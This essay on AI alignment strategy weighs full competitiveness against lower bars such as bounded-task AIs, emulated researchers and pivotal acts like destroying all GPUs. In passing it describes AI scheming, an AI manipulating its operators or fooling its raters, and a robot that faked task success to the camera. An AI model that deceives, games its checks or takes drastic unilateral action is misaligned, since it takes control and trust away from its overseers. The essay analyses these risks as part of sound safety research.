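# Lower bars than full competitiveness for aligned AI: bounded tasks, decisive acts and automated alignment research

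## Why a safe AI is asked to match its rivals, and what a lower bar must show

An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users intend, even when it could do something else. Alignment is also the name of the research field that tries to build such systems. Researchers in the field worry most about systems more capable than their supervisors, because such a system might pursue some other aim, and its supervisors might not notice or might be unable to stop it.

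A method for alignment can work and still change very little. If a laboratory builds a trustworthy system that is slower, more expensive and weaker than a rival's untrustworthy one, most buyers may well choose the rival's. Many alignment researchers therefore also ask for competitiveness, meaning that an aligned system should compare well with the best unaligned alternative in performance, cost and date of availability. The alignment tax is their name for the extra cost, lost performance or delay that comes from making a system aligned.

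Several proposals set a lower bar than full competitiveness. Depending on the proposal, an aligned AI would only need to carry out a limited task, perform one decisive act, or do alignment research, and it could be uncompetitive at everything else. To judge these proposals, we need to know what the higher standard was meant to achieve.

### The argument for competitiveness

Alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the best-known case for the higher standard in February 2017. *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to his work, describes the aim as stopping a race to the bottom among builders of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most intellectual work. It refers readers to his essay *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment* for the reasoning.

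Christiano observed that one can easily avoid building an unsafe AI by building a spreadsheet instead, so a safe alternative has to be judged by how much one gives up by choosing it. His ideal was an aligned system as efficient and capable as the best that anyone could build by any means, with no extra engineering for each field of use, little extra data or computation, and no ban on particular techniques. He allowed alignment to require some extra resources, provided that they shrink relative to the total. If a system takes resources R, and aligning it takes a further C(R), the method succeeds when C(R)/R falls towards zero as systems become more powerful. *Scalable AI control*, a page on Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment theory, defines the goal as minimising the gap between how well AI systems can serve our values and how well they can pursue other ones.

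Suppose nobody finds such a method. Developers and users who want reliable control over their systems will have to accept less efficient ones, and some will decline. By default, the most efficient systems will come from whoever is willing to run the largest risk of catastrophe. A careful developer who holds back mostly just falls behind. The way out is coordination, such as a rule requiring every developer to invest enough in alignment or not to deploy certain kinds of AI. Christiano thought such rules would be a headache to enforce within one country. They are harder to enforce between countries, because a less prudent state can overtake one that slows its own industry. So a developer that adopts an uncompetitive method alone can't expect it to protect the world.

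Christiano expected society to make some sacrifice for reliable AI, but a larger sacrifice makes the necessary agreement harder to reach, so he wanted researchers to make the coordination problem they left to the rest of the world as easy as they could. He also wanted to guard against self-deception. It is fairly easy to tell whether a method is plausibly competitive, but very hard to say in advance how uncompetitive an uncompetitive method will be, and it is tempting to conclude that things will probably be fine.

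He considered one crude way to ask for less, which is to give up on superhuman performance. He thought this would lose a great deal of value and would last only as long as everyone with access to AI agreed to handicap their systems.

Some researchers doubted that the standard was worth holding to. They argued that full competitiveness may be impossible, especially if a method must also meet Christiano's other demands, which are to work even in the worst case and to keep working as systems grow stronger. People might never learn that it is impossible, and could spend years failing to meet a requirement that good outcomes did not need. Christiano answered that if the demands can't be met, the first priority is to find out exactly why, because the obstacles would then guide less ambitious work.

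The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, loosens the requirement in a different way. He defines "fully competitive safety" as being able to keep up with even extremely incautious developers, all the way to the most powerful AI anyone could build. "Adequately competitive safety" requires only that the tax is low enough, given the competitors who actually exist, that humans do not lose control to AI systems. Carlsmith thinks the adequate kind suffices. He adds that nearly everyone has a reason to avoid losing control, so better information and shared safety techniques might persuade reckless developers to be more careful. This seems right as a definition of what is needed, but it is less useful as a target because the required level depends on rivals' progress and caution, which researchers can only guess at. Christiano's worry about optimistic guessing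 therefore applies fully here.

### Performance, cost and date

Competitiveness is several properties, and a system can have one without the others. In *Three kinds of competitiveness*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) calls a system performance-competitive insofar as it does the relevant tasks as well as competing systems, cost-competitive insofar as it costs less to build or run, and date-competitive insofar as its makers can finish it sooner than the competition, or not much later.

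In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the burden of aligning a model into three taxes. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with the unaligned model. A development tax is the effort and money spent on aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computation and pay for people who give feedback. A time-to-deployment tax is the calendar time needed to turn a raw model into a sufficiently aligned one. For GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, Leike roughly guessed that the development tax was 5 to 20 percent of the model's development cost. The delay was about nine months, and his team later got a comparable process down to three. He did not expect the delay to keep shrinking by itself, since more capable models will at some point need different techniques.

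The two lists match only roughly, because lost performance can turn into cost. Leike proposed measuring a performance tax by how much extra computation the aligned model needs, when it is used, to regain the performance lost to alignment. Generating two answers to every query and keeping the better one doubles the computation, so the tax is 100 percent. Generating four answers for a tenth of all queries gives a tax of 30 percent by the same definition (Leike's own figure is 40, which counts the first answer as an extra one). Spending money on more computation can therefore make up for a weaker model, but it is much less clear that money can make up for a model that arrives late.

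An aligned system can match a rival on one kind of competitiveness and fall behind on others. In an invented case, a careless developer charges $10 a job for the use of its system. A careful developer's aligned system does the same jobs equally well, but it costs $12 a job and arrives six months later. Whether the aligned system is competitive depends on the future it arrives in, and the answer is different in each of the three futures Kokotajlo sketches.

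| The future | The extra 20 percent | The six months |
|---|---|---|
| One project's AI improves so fast that whoever owns it gains a decisive advantage | Hardly matters, since such a project can attract investment | Fatal |
| Over several decades, billions of AI agents come to dominate the economy | Serious, since the cheaper design spreads | Hardly matters |
| Powerful factions manoeuvre against each other for almost a decade, with AI advisers | Minor next to the quality of the advice | Probably minor |

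By Kokotajlo's own numbers for the sudden case, a project whose system is twice as capable at half the price still loses if it takes 100 days longer. The careful developer also can't improve on every count at once. Three more months of engineering might remove the surcharge, but the delay would be the right decision only in the gradual case.

In an ordinary market, a small alignment tax may be enough to make an AI lose to its rivals. Leike thought that even a 10 percent tax might be prohibitive, because a model's customers can easily switch suppliers. He pointed to OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with more conservative safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was adopted less widely. He noted that this is only a correlation, and the products differed in other ways.

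Sometimes, though, the tax is negative. A raw language model is hard to direct because nobody has trained it to help. InstructGPT is GPT-3 after alignment training. In OpenAI's tests, people on average preferred a version of it with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the raw GPT-3 with 175 billion. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that the old prediction of a significant tax looks increasingly unlikely. It reports a survey of over a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers, about 65 percent of whom disagreed that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive.

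That survey measures attitudes to research, so it is weak evidence about the size of any tax. The InstructGPT result is better evidence, but it concerns helpfulness, where alignment gives customers what they want. Guarding against scheming, in which a system covertly pursues a hidden objective, is different because customers notice the tax but may never see the benefit. markovial and Dakara explain the alignment tax by describing two extremes. With no tax, nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned system, while with the maximum tax, aligning a system makes it useless. They expect the truth to lie somewhere between. A lower bar is needed only if the tax is above zero.

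### Asking for less

Christiano's argument assumes that the aligned system must keep up with its rivals for years, across most kinds of work. If the system could do one thing after which the rivalry no longer mattered, it would need to be good only at that thing.

A lower bar is the claim that an aligned system need only be good enough for a named task, rather than match unaligned rivals in general. *Alignment tax*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits Christiano with two approaches to the tax. People can find ways to bear it, through persuasion or coordination, or they can reduce it by making algorithms easier to align. A lower bar adds a third approach, finding a task where even a heavy tax does little harm.

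Suppose the computation for one round of alignment research by an AI would cost, before any tax, 1 percent of what it costs to develop the next AI system. A performance tax of 1,000 percent would multiply that by eleven, to 11 percent of the development cost. Leike concluded that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable for this research, depending on how much work there is to do, because the AI isn't selling anything in a market. A 10 percent tax might ruin a commercial product. He added that the tax must not rise much from one generation of AI to the next, or it compounds. The time tax still matters, because if alignment research falls behind the growth of AI capabilities, someone has to slow that growth, which brings back the coordination problem that Christiano wanted to keep small.

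The proposals fall into three groups. Some would give the AI a single bounded task, limited in scope and in the effort needed to complete it. Others would use AI for a decisive act that ends the danger, usually by preventing anyone else from building a destructive AI. The third group, which includes Leike's proposal, would have AI systems do alignment research well enough to solve the problem for their more capable successors. The groups overlap because a bounded task is most attractive when completing it would also be decisive.

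A decisive act, which alignment researchers call a pivotal act, is a single action, done with AI, that secures a better long-run outcome. Arbital's *Pivotal act* requires that the act make a large positive difference a billion years later. It adds that since about 2021 researchers have used the term only for good events that overturn the current strategic situation. An AI destroying humanity would also make a difference a billion years later, but they would call that an existential catastrophe.

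Arbital describes "pivotal act" as a guarded term, one whose definition people keep narrow on purpose because they expect others to stretch it. People are tempted to stretch such a term when someone shows that their favoured project matters less than they hoped, and they look for a chain of effects that would make it relevant. One of Arbital's examples is a researcher who takes a grant for AI safety and writes a paper about driverless vehicles putting truckers out of work. Unemployment could slow economic growth, which could make countries more hostile to each other, which would make it harder for them to prevent an AI arms race. Even if every link holds, trucking is only one of many influences on relations between states, and the paper barely changes the danger from advanced AI. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* repeats the warning for readers who had begun to use the phrase loosely.

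To show which events count as pivotal, Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck that holds a few aces, which stand for superintelligences. Red aces are the hoped-for kind and black aces the fatal kind, and dealing continues until an ace turns up or some other card ends the game. A card that changes the aces still in the deck from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent is highly desirable but not pivotal. A card that slows the dealing by 1 percent is not pivotal either. Nor is curing cancer, because the dealing would go on as before.

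It also matters who acts. *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* imagines worldwide defences that can physically shut down equipment running rogue AI agents. It would be a pivotal act if a single institution imposed these defences, but several states and companies could reach the same outcome through a joint process. The distinction matters for Christiano's argument because a developer acting alone doesn't need the broad agreement that a group of states would.

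### The four tests

According to Arbital, the central question for any limited AI is which pivotal act it could perform while being "a whole lot safer to build" because it doesn't do some other things. Safety alone is trivial to get, since a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it is perfectly safe, as is Google Maps, but neither will save anyone. Christiano makes the same point with a spreadsheet. Anyone proposing a lower bar therefore has to show that meeting it would be enough, that it is easier than full competitiveness, that it can be done in time, and that someone could tell it had worked.

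Whether a lower bar is enough depends on the state of the world after the AI has finished the task. On Carlsmith's definition, a developer can solve the alignment problem and still be too late, because a rogue AI is already loose, the developer has too little power compared with less cautious ones, or its solution cannot keep up in a continuing race. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, he says that a good intermediate goal makes it clear why the path becomes much easier from there. If rivals carry on as before once the task is complete, Christiano's argument applies again.

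A bar that seems lower can still require the same AI system. According to Arbital, most interesting tasks turn out to require general cognitive capabilities, and most interesting goals can require an arbitrarily complicated understanding of what people value. A developer with such a task still faces the problem it had hoped to avoid. The useful comparison is between the system the task needs and the general-purpose aligned system that the lower bar was meant to replace.

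The careful developer in the invented case is also six months behind. A lower bar that allows for its higher price does not reduce that delay unless an earlier, weaker system can do the job. Otherwise, the developer must build, align and use the system within its lead time, which is the time between its reaching a capability and its nearest rival doing so.

According to the notes behind *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, success does not strictly require checking that a system is safe, because a safe system stays safe whether or not anyone knows it. But the person deciding whether to switch it on needs some reason to believe it is safe. The notes distinguish confidence that comes from examining an output from confidence that comes from examining the process that produced it. Anyone can check a claimed factorization of a large number by multiplying the factors, but nobody has such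 a simple procedure for checking a long argument that the next AI system is safe. Trust in that argument therefore has to rest partly on knowledge of the system that wrote it.

A proposal can pass one of these tests by making another harder to pass. This is called moving the difficulty, because dropping one requirement creates a need for more capability, more checking, a longer lead or more political agreement. One commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* thinks the idea of a pivotal act does this by its nature, and calls it a "wrong-way reduction". In the commenter's view, it replaces the large, messy problem of reducing the risk from AI with a crisp but harder one, such as designing nanobots that destroy computer chips. The commenter offers this as an estimate, and it could be true of some acts and false of others. Some defenders of pivotal acts would not dispute that the act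 is hard, since they hold that no weak pivotal act exists.

Shifting the difficulty from alignment to something else may still be an improvement. In Carlsmith's account, safe AI development depends on the ability to develop new capabilities safely, to judge how risky a development is, and to hold back when it is too risky. As he understands it, the leadership of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group long pessimistic about alignment, favours a global pause on AI first and then enhanced human labour, for example emulations of human brains, to do the remaining work. This plan requires far less of alignment techniques than Christiano did. It depends almost entirely on holding back, possibly for a long time, since the emulations may be slow to arrive. People will see this as a large gain or none at all, depending on whether they think governments could agree to a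 pause.

Other trade-offs are harder to escape. A task big enough to matter usually takes a more capable system, which is usually harder to align. If the developer restricts the system until it is easy to align, it comes to resemble the painted rock. The conflict between checking and time is even plainer. Suppose the careful developer now has a six-month lead instead of a lag. If it needs four months to align and use its system and three to test it properly, the rival catches up a month before it finishes. If it skips the tests, it finishes with two months to spare but has no good reason to trust the result.

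## An AI limited to one bounded task: building emulations of human researchers

The most direct way to ask less of an aligned AI is to give it one limited job at a time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed this idea, and Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* sets it out. A task-limited AI follows orders from people, and it can complete each order with bounded effort and resources. An order to paint a car pink fits this description, but an order to make the world as pink as possible doesn't, because more effort always gives a better result.

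The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls such an AI a genie, in contrast to a Sovereign, which pursues long-term goals on its own. A Sovereign has to decide what would be good for the world, so its builders must get its values right before they switch it on.

A task-limited AI might be easier to make safe for four reasons. Its users can answer questions before and during the job, if the AI notices an ambiguity. It needs only enough power for the job, whereas a Sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. The job ends, so its effects can stay limited in space and time. And the users have to describe only that job. Telling an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients is hard, but it may be much simpler than telling it everything people value.

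Arbital describes the improvement as a step from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". Whoever gives the limited AI its orders also has great power over everyone else, and the temptation this creates lasts as long as the AI is in use. With a Sovereign, that temptation mostly ends when development ends. Yudkowsky advised researchers to think about Sovereigns first and write down every problem they find. Someone who starts with the limited AI may drop problems from the list too early.

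### Choosing the least dangerous thinking

Each bit of extra capability in the first very capable AI would add some danger. Under the minimality principle, or principle of least everything, its developers should use it only for the least dangerous plan that stops the next AIs from destroying the world, perhaps six months later. "Dangerous" here refers to the thinking the AI has to do, which can be quite different from how alarming the plan looks.

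For example, an AI that writes persuasive speeches has to model the people who will hear them, and an AI that models people well can also manipulate its operators. An AI that builds molecular machines and understands only molecules and machines is much less able to do that, even though speechwriting looks like the safer task. This second AI is what Arbital calls a "behaviorist genie", one that understands the material world very well but models human minds only in very limited ways, or not at all.

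The same principle applies inside the AI. Searching for strategies across every field is riskier than searching within one, so the designers would allow the wider search only rarely and with their explicit permission.

Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* explains what else the designers would need, using the deliberately silly example of an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. A safe AI would paint the cars without painting everything else in case it is a car, running over people in the way, or leaving behind self-copying paint machines that keep going after the last car. If someone pressed the abort button, any paint machines it had built would have to stop along with the AI.

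One design idea is a low-impact AI, which avoids all large effects in the hope that "large" is easier to define than "bad". Such an AI could fill a cauldron without building a self-copying robot that floods the neighbourhood. But if it followed the rule too literally, it might freeze everything in place or, when asked to paint a car, alter people's brains so that nobody notices the new colour. Mild optimisation is meant to prevent this. The AI would paint the car, keep the side effects fairly small, and stop. Mildness is hard to maintain, though, because an AI that accepts any good-enough result might also accept building a second AI that tries much harder.

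Conservative concepts keep the AI close to its examples. If 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and 4, 14 and 28 do not, the simplest rule is "odd numbers", and a more conservative one is "odd numbers from 3 to 19". An AI that learned about burritos conservatively would make one very similar to those it had seen, so it would not need to see a poisonous burrito to avoid making one. Sometimes the examples fit two different concepts. If every photograph of a hidden tank shows a sunny day and every photograph of an empty forest shows a cloudy one, the AI should ask its user whether it is supposed to look for tanks or sunshine.

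These are all open research problems, and small versions of them turn up in ordinary work. In the discussion under Arbital's list, a commenter passes on a story from the robotics researcher Chelsea Finn. Her group trained a robot to recognise when a block was in a slot, and then to achieve what it recognised as success. The robot held the block far from the slot, in a position where it looked to the camera as if it were inside. The researchers apparently fixed this by adding information about the robot's joints. They were able to fix it because they saw the mistake and could try again, but the builders of a molecular-machine AI might not get a second try.

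### Fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed

The task has to change what happens afterwards, and painting cars, for example, would not protect anyone from the next AI. In Arbital's example, the AI is not allowed to model human minds in great detail but can build molecular machines. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed "with minimum simulation error". They then use the device to copy fifty researchers into computers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed.

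These copies would have to be emulations in the strict sense. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a computer model that produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A simulation only has to match the outputs. An AI trained on someone's diary could imitate that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would most likely make one up.

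In one calendar year, each of the fifty would live through 10,000 years, and together they could do 500,000 researcher-years of work. The number of years each researcher can work matters as well as the total, because half a million people working for one year would put in the same hours but could not build on a result that took fifty years to reach. Arbital therefore counts the upload as pivotal even though the researchers might still fail. Without it, the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed, with little time to check their work.

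This plan also requires the AI to design the device without simulating whole human brains as test cases, because it is not allowed to model minds in that much detail. The first complete human brain it runs would therefore be a researcher's. Arbital lists the separate problem of explaining to an AI how accurate a simulation must be for the person in it not to be psychotic.

The order also doesn't specify how to measure the error or when to stop reducing it. The errors that matter are those that change the person, and a slight fault in how the brain learns could matter more than thousands of misplaced signals. Because the order is to minimise the error, the AI could always use more resources to make it slightly smaller. A properly bounded order would name a level of error at which the AI should stop, and someone would have to know which level is good enough.

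The choice of people to emulate also matters. At this speed, an hour outside is more than a year inside, so a supervisor who sleeps for eight hours wakes up to nine years of new work by people who have had that long to reconsider their situation. People who are keen on uploading today also tend to worry about AI safety, which might help with selection, but human motives don't guarantee safe behavior. Carlsmith thinks that we are comfortable with other people largely because society limits what any one of them can do, and that history gives little reason to expect humans to turn down a takeover that would probably succeed. He adds that people are not especially willing to be shut down or modified, whereas a well-designed AI might be.

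Fifty sane and honest researchers would still have to solve the alignment problem. They would think 10,000 times faster, but their experiments might not run any faster. If they trained an AI on ordinary computers for three months, the wait would feel like 2,500 years to them. Unless the task also included faster computers for experiments, most of their work would have to be theory.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

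In the comments under *Task-directed AGI*, Christiano and Yudkowsky argued over whether the restriction is worth having. Christiano thought it provided "relatively little safety at a great cost". He objected to requiring people to actually give the genie each short-term order, and preferred an AI that predicts what order they would give and acts on the prediction. If people have to make every medium-term or long-term decision themselves, the system soon becomes impractical, especially when they need advice from other AI systems that are also waiting for human decisions.

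To isolate the difference, Christiano proposed modifying a genie that behaves safely with human involvement. Whenever the original genie would consult a person, the modified one does so only with a small probability and otherwise predicts the answer. Christiano claimed that the modified genie fails catastrophically only if it makes a wrong prediction or the original would have failed too. He also claimed that, if the people behave sensibly, a prediction would have to be obviously and badly wrong to cause a catastrophe. An AI doesn't need a subtle grasp of ethics to predict that its user won't give an order that leads to the user's death. Christiano expected most mistakes about people to be regrettable but harmless, and quite unlike the behavior of an AI pursuing some alien goal. He set aside one exception, an AI that makes strange predictions because it thinks it is inside a simulation.

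Yudkowsky compared the genie with a Sovereign, an AI that decides by itself what is good in the long term, and he thought it more likely than not that a Sovereign is much harder to build. For example, an AI might make a burrito with few side effects even if it could never predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He also allowed that nearly all the difficulty might lie in getting an AI to do anything its designers specify, in which case giving it only bounded orders would remove very little of it.

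He mostly accepted Christiano's weaker claim about the modified genie, but doubted that the genies people would want to build could predict them reliably at the most critical moments. For example, a person might be able to look into ten barrels when the AI can't. If the first nine hold red balls and the tenth holds white ones, the AI will predict "red" for the tenth, which is a reasonable guess but obviously wrong to the person. A person might also raise a vital objection in only about one of every hundred rounds of orders. The most likely prediction for any single round is then silence, so an AI that always acts on the most likely prediction will never take the objection into account. This second failure seems avoidable, because the AI could draw its predictions at random in proportion to their probabilities. The first is harder to avoid, because the AI lacks information that the person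 has.

Christiano's point about cost is fairly weak for the brain scanner, because this AI does one job and its operators may not need it once the emulated researchers are running. His modified genie doesn't help much here either, because it works by predicting people, and this AI isn't allowed to model them in detail.

That bar has become harder to meet since the exchange, because today's leading AI systems learn from huge amounts of human writing. Carlsmith notes that building an AI with no exposure to subjects such as human psychology would require a substantial departure from standard training. So Christiano seems to have been right that AI systems would learn a great deal about people, and a behaviorist genie now looks harder to build than an AI that understands its users. Yudkowsky's worry still applies, since it concerns rare and critical cases, and good predictions in ordinary cases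 are weak evidence about those.

A separate objection is that a narrow instruction may be no simpler to specify than human values. If someone tells an AI to put a strawberry on a plate without undesirable side effects, nearly all the difficulty is in defining "undesirable", which depends on what people care about. "Whatever this agent wants" may have a fairly short mathematical definition, in which case pointing an AI at human values as a whole could be easier than specifying the narrow instruction.

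Defenders of limited tasks reply that it is very hard to learn what people want in new situations, and that an AI can fool the people who rate its answers. They also doubt that anyone could get a full Sovereign working within a few months or years of the first AGI, even if it were simpler to define. They expect an almost-right bounded task to do less damage than an almost-right set of values.

Some of them would reduce the dependence on values by limiting what the AI thinks about, for instance to a few cubic feet of space. Intense activity in a small space would still affect its surroundings, if only through waste heat, but waste heat isn't designed to escape notice, as a hostile plan might be. The larger problem is that nobody knows how to restrict an AI's thoughts in this way. The restriction would also suit only part of the emulation task. An AI could perhaps build the brain scanner while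 thinking about nothing outside one room, but to judge whether the emulated person is still sane, it would have to think about a human mind.

### Brain emulation in 2025 and 2026

Emulation is part of what Carlsmith calls the "enhanced human labor" path, which also includes biological enhancement and brain-computer interfaces. This path is appealing because enhanced people may have human values by default, whereas a developer has to give them to an AI. Of these methods, only emulation also offers an AI's speed and ease of copying. A narrow "scientist AI" could help to develop emulation, and would have less need to think about subjects such as game theory and computer security than an AI working on alignment. Carlsmith supports careful work on this path. But he worries that it would require too much restraint from AI developers, especially if AI advances quickly, and he finds it "no more comforting"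 than having AI systems do the alignment research.

How much restraint it would take depends on how far away emulation is. Brain mapping has advanced fastest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing one neuron cost about $16,500 in the first map of the roundworm *C. elegans* and costs roughly $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. In September 2026, Januszewski and Jain's *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map is advancing neuroscience* presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system. For the mouse, a 2023 estimate was up to 17 years and at least $7 billion for human proofreading. Max Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* (Asimov Press) describes a newer method that could take about five years and cost $100 million.

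To emulate a brain, researchers need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs as well as how the neurons are wired together. No method yet records every signal from at least 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain. Scientists have had the complete wiring of the roundworm, for example, for nearly four decades. Yet according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, the most advanced model of the whole worm reproduces its basic movements but cannot learn.

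Large simulations can give a misleading impression of progress. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* reported a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons, run on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. Its builders drew on databases of cell types and connections, so it isn't a copy of any particular mouse. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a planned model of the human brain that scientists would train on data collected over five years, and reports doubts about its usefulness and feasibility. A model trained to match recordings could do so without reproducing their causes, in which case Zanichelli and colleagues would call it a simulation.

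The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* predicts that human brain emulation is a few decades away. Schons estimated that the first emulation would arrive in the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars, but said it could easily take 20 to 50 years longer.

The first emulations would also be far slower than Arbital's. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates a top speed of about five times normal on current chips. An emulation spread over 20,000 chips would have to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. The calculation alone takes about 11 microseconds per step. The chips have 20 microseconds per step at five times normal speed but only 10 at ten times, which is too little. The memo describes these estimates, many of them made with the AI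 model Claude, as rough, but even a large error would leave the top speed far below 10,000 times normal.

| Fifty emulated researchers | At 10,000 times normal speed | At 5 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher-years in one calendar year | 500,000 | 250 |
| Calendar time for a century of thought | Under 4 days | 20 years |
| Years each researcher has in a six-month lead | 5,000 | 2.5 |

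The fifty slower emulations would need a million chips, which would cost about $17.5 billion a year at the memo's prices. A developer could hire 250 ordinary researchers for a tiny fraction of that.

Emulation research might also increase the danger. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would have to produce partial emulations before whole ones, and that the partial ones would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Arbital's own list of possible catastrophes includes a very detailed brain scan that reveals the brain's algorithms and quickly leads to an unaligned AI. The 2026 memo estimates that $100 million of emulation research would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. This is somewhat reassuring about today's small field, but we can infer little from it about a project that suddenly has fifty complete scans.

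### The four tests

Whether the task would be enough depends mostly on how fast the emulations run. Fifty good researchers with 5,000 years to think before the nearest rival arrives might well solve the problem, if thought alone can solve it, but with two and a half years they would have little advantage over ordinary researchers. In both cases they produce a method, and someone still has to build an AI with it. Christiano's argument for competitiveness then applies again, unless that AI protects the world or rival developers also adopt the method.

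The claim that the task is easier is only partly convincing. The builders don't have to give the AI a full account of human values, which could save a lot of work, but they need extraordinary engineering. At 10,000 times normal speed, each step must finish in 10 nanoseconds, during which light travels about three metres, so a warehouse of today's chips can't do it. The AI would have to invent the computer as well as the scanner. It would have to be superhuman at engineering while knowing very little about people, but the usual way of training capable systems teaches them a lot about people.

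Timing is the plan's weakest part. If AGI arrives within the next 20 years, emulation will probably come after it. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a superintelligent AI would need about six months to finish the work if nearly everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. Laboratory-grown neurons take one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them, and the project would then have to test the method on at least one mouse before scanning a human. Molecular machines might shorten this, though the memo expresses doubt that even a superintelligence would find a much better way to scan a brain. A developer with a six-month lead would use up all of it before the first emulated researcher was running. The plan therefore needs either a much longer lead or a pause in AI development, and MIRI's leadership favours pausing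 first.

Even with a pause, it would be hard to check whether an emulation is faithful. The field has no standard test for this, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that nobody knows which biological details an emulation must include. Most demonstrations so far leave out the changes in the brain that make learning possible, and an emulation without them might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. According to the memo, getting those changes slightly wrong would probably have effects like those of long-term drug use. The person would be recognisable, but their learning, emotions and personality would have shifted. A short interview might not reveal these differences.

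High speed would help with longer tests, since an emulation would live through a month in under five minutes. But each time a test failed, a person could go mad inside a computer. And because the known scanning methods destroy the brain, the testers couldn't compare the copy with a living original.

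## Destroying all AI chips as the measure of a decisive act

The emulation plan takes too long because rival developers keep working while the AI builds its brain scanner. A more direct plan would use the AI to stop the rivals. Yudkowsky's standard example is to destroy all the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most large AI systems.

Yudkowsky gave an early version in September 2021, in a written conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI governance researcher. In their example, the first builders of AGI have it design tiny self-copying machines that spread through the open air, melt GPUs and do nothing else. In June 2022 Yudkowsky shortened this to "burn all GPUs" in *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone.

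### What the example measures

Yudkowsky does not recommend burning all GPUs, because the machines would have to hunt for chips in a complicated world and the designers would have to get far too many details right. He told Ngo that he had an easier act in mind but did not name it. He thinks that every act strong enough lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people will seriously consider in public. He uses the GPU example to show roughly how powerful the AI would have to be and how unacceptable its task would look. He calls the example a slight overestimate of the power needed. If it were exact, burning GPUs would be the smallest sufficient task, and he could no longer deny recommending it.

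He also uses the example to test other people's alignment methods, asking how each would align an AI that could shut down all the world's GPUs. In his experience, many clever-sounding proposals fail this test because an AI built that way either couldn't shut down the GPUs or would no longer be easy to align if it could.

Yudkowsky has not disclosed the easier act, however, so nobody else can check that burning GPUs takes only slightly more power. If some sufficient act takes far less, his test rules out methods that would have been good enough.

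Yudkowsky sets the bar for alignment very low. He would accept a powerful AI that performs the act with a less than 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. It doesn't have to share human values, match its rivals on price or be useful for anything else. He thinks almost all of the difficulty is in getting from near-certain extinction to a real chance that anyone survives, and that bringing the risk below 5 percent from there would take only slightly more effort. He requires almost nothing that Christiano asked for, but his AI must do something that no group of humans can do.

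It must also do this quickly. In 2021 he expected, at best, a period of three months to two years in which only a few actors would have AGI. After that, too many people would have a system that would destroy the world if someone made it intelligent enough.

### The argument that no weak act exists

An AI is passively safe if it is too weak to do serious harm, even if its designers have failed to align it. A "pivotal weak act" would be a task that a passively safe AI could do and that would still prevent anyone from building a destructive AI. Yudkowsky argues that there are no such acts, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

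1. If an AI is too weak to stop other developers, one of them will build an AI that destroys the world, probably within months or a few years.
2. Stopping the other developers takes abilities that people lack. If people could do it by themselves, they could do it now, without waiting for AI.
3. An AI with those abilities is not passively safe. It is safe only if its designers have succeeded in aligning it.
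4. So no task is both easy enough for a passively safe AI and powerful enough to stop the other developers.

The conclusion follows if the three premises are true. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who opposes the strategy, calls this passage correct and important, but takes it as a reason why no single actor should attempt a pivotal act.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano's reply to the essay, disputes the first premise. He thinks aligned AI systems could reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating the risk convincingly, and by using up the opportunities that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. No single contribution would have to be decisive. Ten measures that each removed a fifth of the remaining risk would together remove almost 90 percent of it. The reduction would be smaller if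 all ten missed the same reckless developer, because the risk from that developer would be as high as before.

A commenter on an earlier post by Critch suggested that a safe leading AI could protect people without stopping anyone, by supplying vaccines, deterring attacks and helping rivals reach agreements. The commenter later withdrew the suggestion and admitted that a careful project spends time on safety and may fall behind. A defender has to keep up with the attackers, so this plan again requires competitiveness.

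The claim that people can't stop AI development without superhuman help is the weakest part of the argument. People fail to do things for many reasons besides a lack of intelligence. Governments may leave AI developers alone because they don't believe in the danger, or because they can't tell whether other governments would keep a promise, and both can change. Later in his conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo pointed out that before anyone knew how to build a nuclear bomb, it would have been hard to describe a workable system of arms control. Once people understood uranium enrichment, they could make much better plans.

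Yudkowsky replies that the other developers don't want to be stopped and are about as capable as the developer who would try to stop them. This is true of a laboratory facing other laboratories, but much less true of a government, which already has far more power than any laboratory.

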